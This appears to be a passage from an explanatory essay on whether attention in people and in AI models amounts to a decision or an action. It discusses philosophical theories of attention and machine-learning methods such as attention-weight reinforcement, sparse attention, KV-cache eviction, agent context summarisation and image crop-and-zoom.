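In *Attention as Selection for Action*, the philosopher Wayne Wu ties attention more closely to action. He imagines someone facing a football and a basketball who can kick with either leg. She has four possible kicks and can do only one at a time. To act, she has to connect one of many inputs with one of many outputs, which Wu calls the Many-Many Problem. On his view, attention is the selection of the input that guides her response. Her intention influences the selection, so if she means to kick the football, its position rather than its colour guides her leg.

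Wu says that a machine that sorts gumballs by size selects without attending, and so does a single neuron that responds to a particular stimulus. For Wu, the person attends, not a subsystem inside her. An attention head is also a subsystem, so its weights wouldn't be attention in his sense. Someone could still argue that the whole model attends when it uses one part of a picture to answer a question. In *Attention as Selection for Action Defended*, Wu relies on a weaker claim, that selecting something to guide a response is enough for attending to it. He shows that many standard experiments fit this claim. In one, people hear two streams of speech and repeat one of them, so they must be attending to that one.

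Wu's critics dispute the connection with action. Henry argues in *Attention as Selection for Action* that if attending is itself an action, and every action needs attention, then attending needs an earlier act of attending, and so on without end. If attending is a reflex, the agent seems to play no part in it. Henry grants that Wu's view can be developed to avoid this dilemma. *A dilemma for ‘selection-for-action’* argues that the view either denies clear cases where something captures our attention or counts many inattentive episodes as attentive.

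In a summary of his book *Movements of Mind*, Wu says that attention is part of an action, "not an extra ingredient". This seems to stop the regress, since attending to the ball is no longer a separate act before the kick. It also limits what his view could show about transformers, because even if a model acts when it answers a question, and its attention is part of that action, it need not have made a further decision about what to observe.

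Wu also denies that selection depends on limited mental capacity. Someone who could process everything needed for all four kicks would still have to select one, because she can't kick both balls with both legs at once. Wu is right about kicking, but she would see both balls equally well whichever one she kicked, so she would lose no information by choosing. So a limit on action is not enough to create a decision problem inside perception.

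### Attention as precision weighting

*Predictive processing* is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on only the errors in its predictions. Some errors reflect a real change in the world and others are noise, so the brain also has to estimate each error signal's reliability, or *precision*, which is one divided by the variance. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, attention is just the process of getting these estimates right and weighting the signals accordingly. Ransom and Fazelpour (2020), in *The Many Faces of Attention*, add that on this theory the total gain on the error signals, meaning how strongly the brain amplifies them, must sum to one. In this respect the theory looks a lot like soft attention, where the weights also sum to one.

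Suppose you see a speaker 10 degrees to your right, and your ears place the voice at 15 degrees. The visual estimate has a variance of 1 and the auditory estimate a variance of 4, so their precisions are 1 and 0.25. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each signal $x_i$ by its precision $\pi_i$:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{\pi_1x_1+\pi_2x_2}{\pi_1+\pi_2}=0.8\times 10+0.2\times 15=11$$

If fog raises the variance of vision to 16, the weights swap to 0.2 and 0.8, and the estimate moves to 14 degrees. In both cases, the weights give the weighted average with the smallest variance. The best weights don't depend on your goals, such as whether you want to greet the speaker or avoid them.

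Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole think the theory fails here. The two films are equally clear, so a person who switches from one to the other can't be responding to a difference in precision. Hohwy replies that a decision to attend could work like the arrow in a standard task introduced by the psychologist Michael Posner. The arrow indicates where a target will probably appear, and people learn to expect a precise signal there. They could likewise learn to expect precise signals from things they decide to attend to, because those signals usually do turn out to be precise. Ransom and colleagues respond that this is equally true of anything we might attend to, so it can't explain why you attend to the office wall and not a bit of lint on your sweater, which you seem to do because you want to.

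In *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, Clark defends the theory against this objection. According to Ransom and Fazelpour, he answers that predictive processing treats desires as a kind of belief, so the wish to attend can itself set the expected precision. This may save the claim that the brain only ever minimises prediction errors, but the weights would then depend on what the person wants as well as on how reliable the signals are.

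Ransom and Fazelpour also describe a hiker in the Pacific Northwest who hears a rustle in a bush. It is probably the wind or a bird, and based on the best estimate of the signal's precision, she would ignore it. She should still attend to it, because it might be a cougar. Whether she should attend depends partly on the value of what she could learn, as in any decision about whether to look. They also argue that the theory can't account for intellectual attention or for attention to features such as colour, and that precision weighting is too common to be attention, because the brain also uses it to combine the senses, as in the example of the voice. So even in people, a process that weights signals according to context isn't necessarily attention, let alone an action.

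### A fixed budget for several signals

The viewer has limited capacity, so following one film makes her worse at following the other. The voice example has no such trade-off, because both signals are about the same location and she wants a single estimate of it.

We can model the limit as a fixed budget of precision, *P*, that she divides between two signals about different things. If the first gets a share *a*, the variances of her two estimates are

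$$\frac{1}{aP}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{(1-a)P}$$

With *P* = 10 and an equal split, both variances are 0.2. Giving 90% to the first reduces its variance to 0.11 and raises the other to 1. The best split now depends on her goals, namely which film matters more to her. If *P* were very large, both estimates would be very accurate under almost any split, so her choice would matter little.

Attention weights also sum to one, but they don't divide up a fixed capacity, because a low weight in one head doesn't make the token's stored value less accurate or keep other heads from using it. But a viewer who misses a pass in the ball game can't recover it, because the film has moved on and the brain no longer has a clear record of the pass.

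A transformer's capacity is limited, and crowding might produce losses like the viewer's in practice. A network would meet the capacity condition more clearly if, unlike standard soft attention, it made the other tokens noisier for the rest of the system each time one token's weight increased.

### An agent with a clean window on a noisy screen

In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) built an artificial agent with this kind of limit to test whether a brain controls its attention better if it has a simplified model of that attention. They call this model an attention schema, by analogy with the body schema, the brain's model of where the limbs are and how they move.

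The agent plays a game of catch on a 10-by-10 grid of pixels. A ball falls one row per timestep for ten timesteps, first diagonally and then straight down, so the agent can't tell early on where it will land. The ball's pixel is always black. Noise turns every other pixel black with probability one half at each timestep, except in the bottom row, which shows the paddle, and in a 3-by-3 window that starts on the ball. At each timestep, the agent can move the window one pixel in any of eight directions and the paddle left or right. Both moves take effect at the next timestep.

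The noise outside the window only partly hides the ball. A grey pixel can't be the ball, so if the ball is equally likely to be at any of ten places in a noisy row, one frame leaves on average 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 candidates. Inside the window, a single frame shows exactly where the ball is.

Wilterson and Graziano used deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network estimates the future reward from each action. Their network had three layers of 200 units and a memory of all the frames in the current game, and it trained on 150,000 games. It gained half a point for each timestep with the ball in the window and lost half a point otherwise. It also gained 2 points for a catch and lost 2 for a miss. The designers therefore rewarded good tracking directly, whereas the version of RAM that learned a similar game was rewarded only for catches.

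The agent also received an attention schema, a second 10-by-10 grid that showed the position of the window and nothing about the ball. With this grid working, the agent kept the ball in the window for about 8.5 of the ten timesteps (a tracking score of about 3.5 out of a possible 5) and caught about 70% of balls (a catching score of about 0.8). When Wilterson and Graziano switched the grid off after training, the agent did much worse at both. When they trained new agents with the grid off from the start, those agents kept the ball in the window for only about 5.4 timesteps (a tracking score of about 0.4).

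The designers supplied this representation of the agent's attention. Wilterson and Graziano argue that the agent learned a second, predictive part, implicit in the network's weights, which relates the window's position to the agent's moves, the ball and the reward. They also point out that the information in the second grid was already in the display, where a patch of clean pixels amid the noise reveals the window's position. Without the grid, the agent had to work out that position from the noise, because its memory held earlier frames but no separate record of its own moves. With a larger network or more training, it might have learned to do so. A modest reading of the result is that an agent controls a movable sensor better if it is given the sensor's position.

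Another test shows why the window's position matters. The clean window removes four or five noisy pixels on average. When Wilterson and Graziano instead removed five noisy pixels at random places across the display, the tracking score peaked at about 0.5, far lower than when the cleaning was concentrated in one window that the agent could control.

The window is meant to represent attention without eye movement, but its moves are look actions under the definition used here. The noise destroys information before the network receives the frame, and the agent's last move determines which part of the frame is affected. Reweighting the pixels afterwards can't restore what the noise removed. In a person watching two films, the corresponding loss happens inside the brain, after the light has arrived. So where the loss happens matters less than whether the rest of the system can still get the information.

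### Rewarding attention weights

*Reinforced Attention Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tries to apply reinforcement learning directly to attention weights, so that training shapes where the model attends as well as what it writes. The paper calls a model's attention over its prompt an "information-gathering policy".

Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, is first trained on worked examples. The reinforcement learning stage builds on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used policy gradient method. The model writes eight responses to each question, and a simple program rewards correct answers and the right format. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight responses are correct and all have the right format, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about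 −0.58. GRPO then makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

Li and colleagues keep this step and add a second loss. For each token *t* in a response, they take the attention weights in the model's last layer, average them over the heads, and get a distribution $p_t$ over all earlier positions, including the picture, the question and the response so far. They compare it with $p_t^{\text{old}}$, the distribution from the old version of the model:

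$$L_{\text{attention}}=\mathbb{E}_t\big[A_t\cdot \text{JSD}(p_t\,\|\,p_t^{\text{old}})\big]$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage of the whole response. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. It is zero when the distributions are identical and at most ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by keeping the new weights close to the old ones when the advantage is positive, and by moving them apart when it is negative.

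The new method scored higher than GRPO on all eight picture benchmarks and on six of the seven video benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Starting model | GRPO | Reinforced Attention Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small details in large pictures) | 70.7 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 84.0 | 81.7 | 86.4 |
| VizWiz (everyday photographs) | 71.2 | 67.9 | 71.7 |
| LongVideoBench (long videos) | 57.0 | 57.9 | 60.1 |
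| NExTQA (events in videos) | 73.7 | 70.7 | 74.1 |
| VideoMMMU (expert knowledge from videos) | 47.6 | 49.7 | 48.6 |

The paper's text gives the gains over GRPO as 5.8 points on V* and 2.8 on ChartQA, but its tables give 4.7 for both. The tables also don't show how much the scores vary between training runs. On V*, GRPO scored 2.1 points below the starting model, so almost half of the 4.7-point gain comes from avoiding that loss.

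### What the attention loss can and cannot reinforce

The only things the model samples are the tokens of its response. Once the tokens are fixed, the network computes the attention weights without any random step. The model therefore doesn't try out places to attend and learn which ones work best, although the phrase "information-gathering policy" suggests that it does. Two responses to the same question with different words usually have different attention weights too. Training never compares two sets of weights for the same words, so the reward can't be used to tell whether the weights or the words made the difference.

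The model doesn't gather new information about the picture either. It receives the whole picture before it writes anything, and Li and colleagues froze the picture encoder during training, so all eight responses start from identical visual tokens. GazeVLM, by contrast, at least writes down a region to focus on.

The formula for the gradient suggests a further problem. Li and colleagues give the derivative of the divergence with respect to each attention weight as

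$$\frac{\partial\,\text{JSD}}{\partial p_t(i)}=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2p_t(i)}{p_t(i)+p_t^{\text{old}}(i)}$$

If the new weights equal the old ones, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The attention loss then has zero gradient, however large the advantage. A policy gradient can be nonzero even when the current and old probabilities are identical. For example, if a network draws an item that has probability 0.6 and gets an advantage of 1.73, REINFORCE raises that item's score in proportion to 1.73 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.69.

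The attention loss can't change the attention weights until something else, most likely the token loss, has changed them. Suppose the old weights on two tokens were 0.6 and 0.4, and the token loss has moved them to 0.7 and 0.3. After a correct response, the attention loss pulls them back towards 0.6 and 0.4. After a wrong one, it pushes them further away, towards 0.8 and 0.2. If the token loss had instead moved them to 0.5 and 0.5, a wrong response would push them towards 0.4 and 0.6. The reward determines whether the weights return or move further away, but it contains no information about which token was the better one to attend to.

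This is a deduction from the formula, and Li and colleagues don't discuss it. It assumes that the old weights come from the model that wrote the responses, as in GRPO. The weights can then differ only if training makes several updates on the same batch of responses, and Li and colleagues don't give the number of updates per batch. With a single update, the attention loss would have no effect. In their introduction, they also write of a "reference" policy instead of the old one. If that meant a fixed earlier model, the gradient would generally be non-zero after the first update, but the loss would still compare the weights with that model's weights and not with better alternatives.

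The improvements may still be real. Li and colleagues also call their loss a regularizer, a term in the training objective that keeps training from changing a model too much or in the wrong way. That description fits the formula better. It would also fit the results on V* and VizWiz, where GRPO scored below the starting model and the new method didn't.

The resolution test gives some support to the claim about information. The advantage over GRPO on V* grew from 1.6 points with at most 512 visual tokens per picture to 6.3 points with at most 2,048. Good weighting may matter more when more tokens share the weight, roughly as one would expect if capacity is limited. But the test doesn't show that attending to one token made another unavailable.

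Li and colleagues also trained the model to copy the attention weights of a larger model, Qwen-2.5-VL-32B, while writing its own responses. This loss uses the same divergence without any advantage, and its gradient isn't zero at the start because the two models' attention weights differ. Adding it to ordinary distillation, which copies the larger model's output probabilities, raised the score on V* from 68.1 to 72.3. Imitation can therefore improve attention weights without a reward.

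### Attention as a guide to credit

*VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses attention weights during reinforcement learning without treating them as a policy. The method is motivated by a weakness of GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage even though only some may depend on the right part of the picture.

Their method first feeds the correct answer to the old version of the model and records how its attention spreads over the picture. This serves as the reference. For each token of a sampled response, it then measures how similar the model's attention is to the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1:

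$$s_t=1-\frac{\text{JSD}(q_t\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})}{\ln 2}$$

where $q_t$ is the attention over the picture at token *t* and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference. Subtracting the average similarity for the response gives each token a positive or negative correction. The method adjusts these corrections for the token's position, rebalances them so that they sum to zero, and adds them to the GRPO advantage.

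If a response has three tokens with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the corrections are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, leaving out the adjustment for position. With their strength set to 0.5, the tokens in a correct response with an advantage of 1.73 get advantages of 1.88, 1.73 and 1.58. In a wrong response with an advantage of −0.58, they get −0.43, −0.58 and −0.73. The first token, which drew on the expected part of the picture, gets more credit for success and less blame for failure, while the average for the response stays the same.

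No gradient flows through the similarities, so the model can't lower its loss by making its attention more similar to the reference. Its attention weights change only because training changes which tokens it is likely to write. On V*, the method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 81.15 to 87.43, compared with 83.25 for GRPO. These scores aren't comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who used an older model.

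Zheng and colleagues first checked whether the attention weights were informative enough for this purpose. They picked out the tokens in a response that attended most strongly to the reference region, then blocked later tokens from attending to those tokens. This lowered the model's probability for its original answer more than blocking the same number of other tokens did. In a second test, incorrect responses were further from the reference on average than correct ones, and this difference almost disappeared when they shuffled the positions in the reference. They treat the weights as a proxy for the model's use of the picture, not as an explanation of its answer.

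## Do language models that skip or delete parts of their context make decisions?

A language model writes by drawing on its context, which consists of the prompt, its own earlier words and any results from tools. Dense attention processes all of the context, even the parts that get a low weight, so developers have built models that save computation by skipping or deleting parts of it. Whether this creates a decision problem depends mostly on whether the model can still access what it left out.

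### The price of a long context

At 128,000 tokens, each attention head computes about 8 billion scores, even with a mask that hides future tokens. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao et al., 2025) estimates that attention takes 70–80% of the time needed to produce a token when the context holds 64,000 tokens. Memory is also a problem because the key-value cache grows with every token. *ForesightKV* (Dong, Liu et al., 2026) puts the cache of Qwen3-4B, a small model, at 4.5 gigabytes for one text of 32,000 tokens.

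*Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce this overhead. Selection methods keep the full cache but use only a few entries at each step. Eviction methods permanently discard entries, which also saves memory but risks losing information that the model will need.

### DeepSeek's indexer

The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) built a selection method called DeepSeek Sparse Attention into its V3.2 model. Before the main attention runs, a small network, the *lightning indexer*, scores every earlier token *s* for the current token *t*:

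$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\big(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s\big)$$

Each indexer head *j* takes the dot product of its query with a token's key, replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU), and multiplies it by a weight $w_{t,j}$. The token's score is the sum over heads. With two heads weighted 0.5 and 2, a token with dot products of 4 and −3 scores 2, and a token with dot products of 1 and 1 scores 2.5. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6% of the earlier tokens near the end of a 128,000-token context.

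DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate the model's dense attention. It first froze the rest of the model, kept dense attention running, and added up the attention weights of all the heads to get one distribution over the earlier tokens. It then trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to bring its scores, after a softmax, closer to that distribution. Next, DeepSeek switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps, on about 944 billion tokens. The indexer still learned only from its imitation loss, because DeepSeek blocked the gradient of the language-modelling loss from reaching it.

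If a skipped token would have improved the answer, the resulting error doesn't directly correct the indexer. In the second stage, the imitation loss also covers only the tokens that the indexer selected, so it can't penalize the indexer for missing a useful token for that query. The error can still affect the indexer indirectly, because the main model adapts its attention to the selection and the indexer then imitates the adapted attention.

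V3.2-Exp performed about as well as its predecessor, which used dense attention, and scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long texts. It also had more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, but it suggests that skipping most of the context did little harm. DeepSeek reports a significant speedup on long texts. The speedup is limited because, as *ADIndex* (2026) points out, the indexer still has to score the entire preceding context for every query. This scoring takes little compute, but the amount still grows with the square of the text's length.

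When the model processes a token in one layer, it can't use the entries outside the selected 2,048. The indexer scores every entry again for the next token, so a skipped entry can come back. The loss is therefore temporary, but a wrong word written in the meantime stays in the text. The indexer also has a key for every token before it selects any, much as the hard captioning model had the features of every cell before it sampled one.

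### Selection learned from the start

Yuan and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, had earlier trained a model with sparse attention from the beginning. Their Native Sparse Attention has three branches, and learned gates set how much each contributes. The first attends to summaries of overlapping 32-token blocks, one starting every 16 tokens. The second attends to every token in 16 selected blocks of 64 tokens, always including the first block and two near the current token. The third covers the latest 512 tokens. With 65,536 tokens in the cache, the model reads about 4,096 summaries, 1,024 tokens from selected blocks and 512 recent tokens, the equivalent of 5,632 tokens.

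The attention weights on the summaries also determine which blocks the second branch reads. Picking the highest-scoring blocks gives no useful gradient, which is the problem straight-through estimators are designed to get around. But the summaries contribute to the output through their own branch, so the language-modelling loss trains them and thereby influences the selection. The loss still provides no comparison between a selected block and one that the model skipped.

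In a model with 27 billion parameters, Native Sparse Attention averaged 0.469 on LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, compared with 0.437 for dense attention. A dense model that computed every score and then kept only the highest ones reached 0.423. At 64,000 tokens, the attention step ran up to 9 times as fast in the forward pass and 6 times as fast in the backward pass. Generation is expected to be 11.6 times as fast, an estimate based on the reduction in memory reads.

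Yuan and colleagues also trained a block selector to imitate attention scores, but it did worse than their own design in a 3-billion-parameter model. This doesn't show that imitation fails in general, because DeepSeek later made it work in V3.2, using an indexer that selected single tokens and starting from a dense model that was already trained.

### Blended entries and expert routing in 2026

DeepSeek (2026) compressed the cache in its V4 models. Some layers shorten it to a quarter of its length, and an indexer selects which compressed entries to attend to. The other layers blend every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries. Both kinds of layer also keep a short window of recent tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs.

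Blending uses a softmax, as soft attention does, but V4 stores the blend itself, whereas soft attention leaves the separate values in the cache for the next query. Once the tokens have left the recent window, no later query can weight them differently within that entry. Blending therefore discards detail permanently, before later queries are computed. Backpropagation can still train the blending weights, because every step of the blend is differentiable and later prediction errors depend on it.

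According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro's accuracy at retrieving one of several similar passages stays above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens and drops to 0.59 at a million. It isn't clear how much of that drop comes from the blending, because there is no uncompressed model to compare against.

These models also use a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks. The model that Yuan and colleagues tested sent each token to 6 of 72 such experts, plus two that processed every token. The token's vector is the same whichever experts receive it, so routing selects a computation without hiding any of the context. In the first few layers of V4, a fixed function of the token's identity determines the route, so the routing there isn't learned.

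### Room for two items out of three

Eviction is harder to get right because the system has to discard entries before the queries that might need them arrive. Suppose a hotel's assistant has stored a guest's arrival date, room preference and nut allergy, and the next question will require exactly one of them. If the assistant can keep only two, it has to drop one before that question arrives.

| Item | Chance that the question needs it | Cost of not having it | Expected loss if deleted |
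|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Room preference | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Nut allergy | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |

The assistant should delete the room preference, even though the allergy is the item least likely to be needed for the question. A rule that deletes the least likely item would delete the allergy and lose 1.0 on average, more than three times the loss from deleting the room preference.

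If the assistant could wait for the question, it could delete either of the two items the question doesn't need and lose nothing, so seeing the question first has a value of information of 0.3. DeepSeek's indexer has the equivalent information because it scores the entries with the current token's query. An eviction method has to select entries to delete without the later queries, and it can't recover them afterward, so it faces a decision problem.

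Whether the loss is permanent can depend on the rest of the software. If the original text is stored elsewhere, the system can process it again. *Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache* (Moschella, Manduchi and Sener, 2026) notes that some systems move entries to slower memory and fetch them back when needed. A wrong guess about which entries to move then causes a delay, but no information is lost.

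### Ranking entries by past attention

The simplest eviction rules keep the entries that received the most attention in the past, on the assumption that they will matter again. H2O (short for heavy-hitter oracle) adds up the attention each entry has received and discards the entries with the lowest totals. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) points out that this favours older entries, which have had longer to collect attention, and that the method is little used because current implementations are slow. SnapKV instead counts only the attention from the last few tokens.

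*PAGE* (2026) compared SnapKV with random deletion on 150 texts of about 4,000 tokens. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had to retrieve information hidden in each text.

| Share of the cache kept | SnapKV, accuracy | Random deletion, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| 50% | 0.833 | 0.033 |
| 25% | 0.760 | 0.000 |
| 12.5% | 0.207 | 0.000 |

Past attention is clearly informative here, at least until the cache gets very small. But tests like this can make eviction look easier than it is. If the question comes at the end of the prompt, it is among the last few tokens, which SnapKV uses to choose what to keep. Much of the uncertainty about what the model will need is then gone before anything is deleted. Moschella and colleagues make this point about RULER, a common test of long-context retrieval.

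SnapKV did much worse in *Who Should Score the Cache?* (2026). Across five settings, models scored 76–93% with the full cache, 28–58% with SnapKV, and 9–22% with H2O. Much of SnapKV's loss was avoidable without any knowledge of the future, since models recovered 83–99% of their full-cache accuracy when the whole network used attention scores from a middle layer.

Even so, past attention can't identify an entry that will only become useful later. *AvoKV-E* (2026) took 892 cache entries from five solutions to maths problems and replayed the next eight steps with and without each one. Removing some entries that had received little attention changed the model's predictions a lot. The paper observes that a rule based only on attention conflates "not yet read" with "not useful". In the hotel example, the nut allergy might get no attention until the guest orders dinner.

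It isn't settled how much the ranking matters. *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026) exempted certain positions from deletion and compared rules for discarding the rest. It found no significant differences among random deletion, H2O, SnapKV and discarding the least recently used entries. Random deletion may have failed so badly in *PAGE* because no positions were protected there.

### Training an evictor on the future

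Dong and colleagues trained a small scoring network to predict which entries a model will need, leaving the language model unchanged. They started with finished reasoning texts, where they could look up how much attention each entry later received. At each deletion step, their reference procedure scores each entry by the highest attention it receives in any later block of text and deletes the lowest-scoring entries. With room for 1,024 entries and a deletion every 256 tokens, this procedure raised the model's prediction loss by 7%, compared with 27% for H2O and 41% for SnapKV. The procedure relies on text that a running model hasn't written yet, so they trained the scoring network to reproduce its rankings.

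The second stage of training used GRPO, the policy gradient method that compares a group of attempts. The state is the current cache, the action is the set of entries to keep, and the reward depends on how much the deletions increase later prediction errors. It counts only tokens that the model was fairly sure of before the deletions and predicts much worse after them. Many of these are numbers, symbols or names from earlier in the text, where one mistake can spoil the rest of a calculation. The reward therefore reflects how much losing an entry harms later predictions, as well as how often the model reads it.

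Dong and colleagues report that on two years of the AIME, a mathematics competition, their method kept 92% of the original performance with about 2,000 entries and 99% with about 4,000. Training does take into account how deletions affect later predictions, but only while replaying a fixed text. A deletion can therefore make the next correct digit less probable during training, but it can't cause the model to write a wrong digit and continue from it, as it could in use.

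Each deletion changes what is left for the next one, so choosing what to delete is also a planning problem in principle. But the trained network scores the entries in the current cache without planning ahead, and the system chooses its deletions from those with the lowest scores.

Moschella and colleagues used REINFORCE to train a separate small policy for each set of keys and values. Each policy ranks the entries, and its reward is lower the more future attention the deleted entries would have received, added up over every possible cache size. The policies were trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens and still beat the rules they were compared with at 128,000. But attention measures how much the model uses an entry, not how much worse it would do without it. If the hotel assistant's future attention matched the chances in the table, this reward would favour deleting the nut allergy. The reward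 is also a sum over separate entries, so it can't represent the joint value of two facts that are useless alone but decisive together, as in the example of the two lamps. Moschella and colleagues call future attention a proxy and suggest adding feedback from the task.

*Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes another method. When the system has to delete part of the cache, the model first writes several short continuations. The system estimates how much each deletion would change the attention output in them, averages the results, and discards the continuations before writing its real answer. This needs no training and is closer to planning than a learned score is, although it predicts the effects of deletions without comparing sequences of them. The gains shrink as the cache gets larger, and performance on some tasks gets worse.

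### Agents that rewrite their own context

A language model working as an agent repeatedly calls tools such as a search engine, and the results soon fill its context. The agent, or the software around it, can then delete old results or replace them with a summary. These operations work on the text itself, so the model could later recover a deleted web page by searching for it again. That repeat search would be a look action, and it would take time.

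Crude rules for freeing up context can improve an agent's performance. DeepSeek tested V3.2 on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. More than 20% of the cases exceeded the model's 128,000-token limit, and the model scored 51.4 with no way to free up space. DeepSeek then tested rules that applied when the context was 80% full. Summarising the history raised the score to 60.2, and deleting all earlier tool calls and their results raised it to 67.6. Neither rule was trained for this test. Most of the benefit seems to come from having room for more searches, so a better score doesn't show that the agent made good choices about what to keep.

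Reinforcement learning can train a model's choice of what to keep, based on the results of that choice. *ContextPilot* (2026) describes SUPO as training one model to both search the web and write the summaries. In the *ContextPilot* version, the model must write a summary when its context reaches 28,500 tokens, and it can take up to 100 steps.

Suppose eight attempts at a question produce eight summaries. Four keep a surname that the agent needs forty steps later, and three of those attempts succeed. The other four leave it out, and only one of those attempts succeeds. Half the attempts succeed, so under GRPO each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. Summaries with the surname get an average advantage of 0.5 and those without it get −0.5, so training makes keeping the surname more likely. GRPO is comparing summaries that the model tried, whereas the loss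 on attention weights in Reinforced Attention Learning doesn't compare alternatives the model tried.

Here the agent loses whatever the summary omits until it finds that information again or the task ends. This is a decision problem, and the training signal includes consequences many steps later. But a fixed threshold determines when the agent summarizes, so it learns only what to keep. Other designs give the model more control over deletion. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) lists two, PENCIL and Free()LM, in which the model can delete reasoning it no longer needs.

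Many systems that manage an agent's context learn from a more immediate signal than the outcome of the task. CoMem, which the same paper describes, rewards a summary if the agent's next action matches the one it would take with the full history. This reward can miss a fact that the agent needs only much later. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summariser to make hidden parts of the record recoverable, without running any task. The context manager in *ARC* (2026) learns from examples of updated notes, with no direct access to the agent's future actions or to feedback from the environment. All three must still leave things out, so they face the same decision problem as SUPO. However, a lost surname affects their training only if it changes the next action, the reconstruction or the example notes.

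## Do vision-language models that crop and zoom decide where to look?

Some vision-language models can get another look at part of a picture before answering, much as a language model can repeat a web search. The model first receives the picture at limited resolution, and can then send a request to the surrounding software for an enlarged view of one part. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was an early public example of a model that crops and zooms while it reasons.

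### A box written as text

The image encoder of a vision-language model turns a picture into a grid of visual tokens, which the language model takes as input together with the question. More tokens preserve more detail but take longer to process. In *Q-Zoom*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026) raised the limit for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 512 to 2,048 visual tokens per picture. Its score on V*, the test of small details in large pictures, rose from 62.8% to 72.3%, but its speed fell from 4.6 to 2.2 examples a second.

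Cropping lets a model use extra tokens for only one region of a picture. In *VLA-Thinker* (2026), a system for robots, the model requests a crop by writing the name of a cropping function, the picture's number and the four coordinates of a box. A program outside the model cuts that box out of the original file, the encoder turns the crop into new tokens, and the model continues with those tokens in its context.

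Suppose a photograph contains a street sign of 80 by 80 pixels, and the software shrinks the photograph to a quarter of its width and height. The sign is now 20 by 20 pixels, smaller than the 28-by-28 patch that one token represents in Qwen2.5-VL. In a crop at the original resolution, the sign covers about eight tokens. If someone changed one letter on the sign, the shrunken photograph might look the same and the model would request the same crop, but the crop would show a different word. The box the model writes therefore determines what the model observes next, which makes the box a look action. The shrunken photograph has the same role as AdaptiveNN's first glance.

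### When the pixels were there all along

A zoom doesn't always work by supplying missing pixels. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, collected questions that three models answered wrongly at first and correctly after seeing the right region enlarged at full resolution. They kept the first view the same and tried second views that take less compute. The table shows the percentage of these failures that each second view corrected on V* and a similar test, ZoomBench, with results for a random region in brackets.

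| Second view of the relevant region | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its existing tokens, repeated | 4 (1) | 9 (4) | 8 (1) |
| The same pixels, encoded again at the same size | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
| The same pixels, enlarged and encoded again | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |

Enlarging a blurry picture fixed about two thirds or more of the failures, even though it adds no information. The models needed new pixels more often when the first view had lost more detail. When that view had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, 23–50% of the failures required new pixels, depending on the benchmark. With four times fewer, the share was 12–23%. On V*, the two Qwen models gained 11–15 points from zooming even when the first view was already at full resolution.

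An enlarged copy of old pixels adds no new information to the system as a whole, which complicates the claim that a crop is a look action. It does give new information to the language model, which works with tokens and has no access to pixels. In one example, a purple object is already visible in the small version, but the model names the colour correctly only after the enlargement. The encoder may have lost the colour or kept it in a form the language model couldn't use. The experiment doesn't show which, but repeating the existing tokens rarely helped.

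Ge and colleagues found that, for objects, enlargement kept helping up to 6–12 times the first view's size per side. Enlarging the whole picture six times per side would avoid the need to choose a region, but it would take 36 times as many tokens. Choosing one region saves most of that computation. A wrong choice wastes some, but the model can still take another crop from the original file.

### Turning a real camera

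A camera with a zoom lens can capture detail missing from the first picture, which cropping can't do. In *Look, Zoom, Understand*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) built a "robotic eyeball", a zoom camera on a mount that turns sideways and up and down. Their model, EyeVLA, receives one wide picture and a request such as "What is the brand of the pen?" It outputs two angles and a zoom setting, and the camera moves once and takes a new picture.

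EyeVLA writes these numbers as tokens worth 5, 2 or 1 in each decimal place, so a turn of 17 degrees becomes 10 + 5 + 2. For the first stage of training, Yang and colleagues converted 50,000 boxes from existing pictures into simulated camera movements. They then used GRPO on 450 scenes where a person had aimed the camera. The reward measured how close the model's box, angles and zoom were to the recorded ones, so EyeVLA learned to match that person's choices and was never rewarded for getting the brand right.

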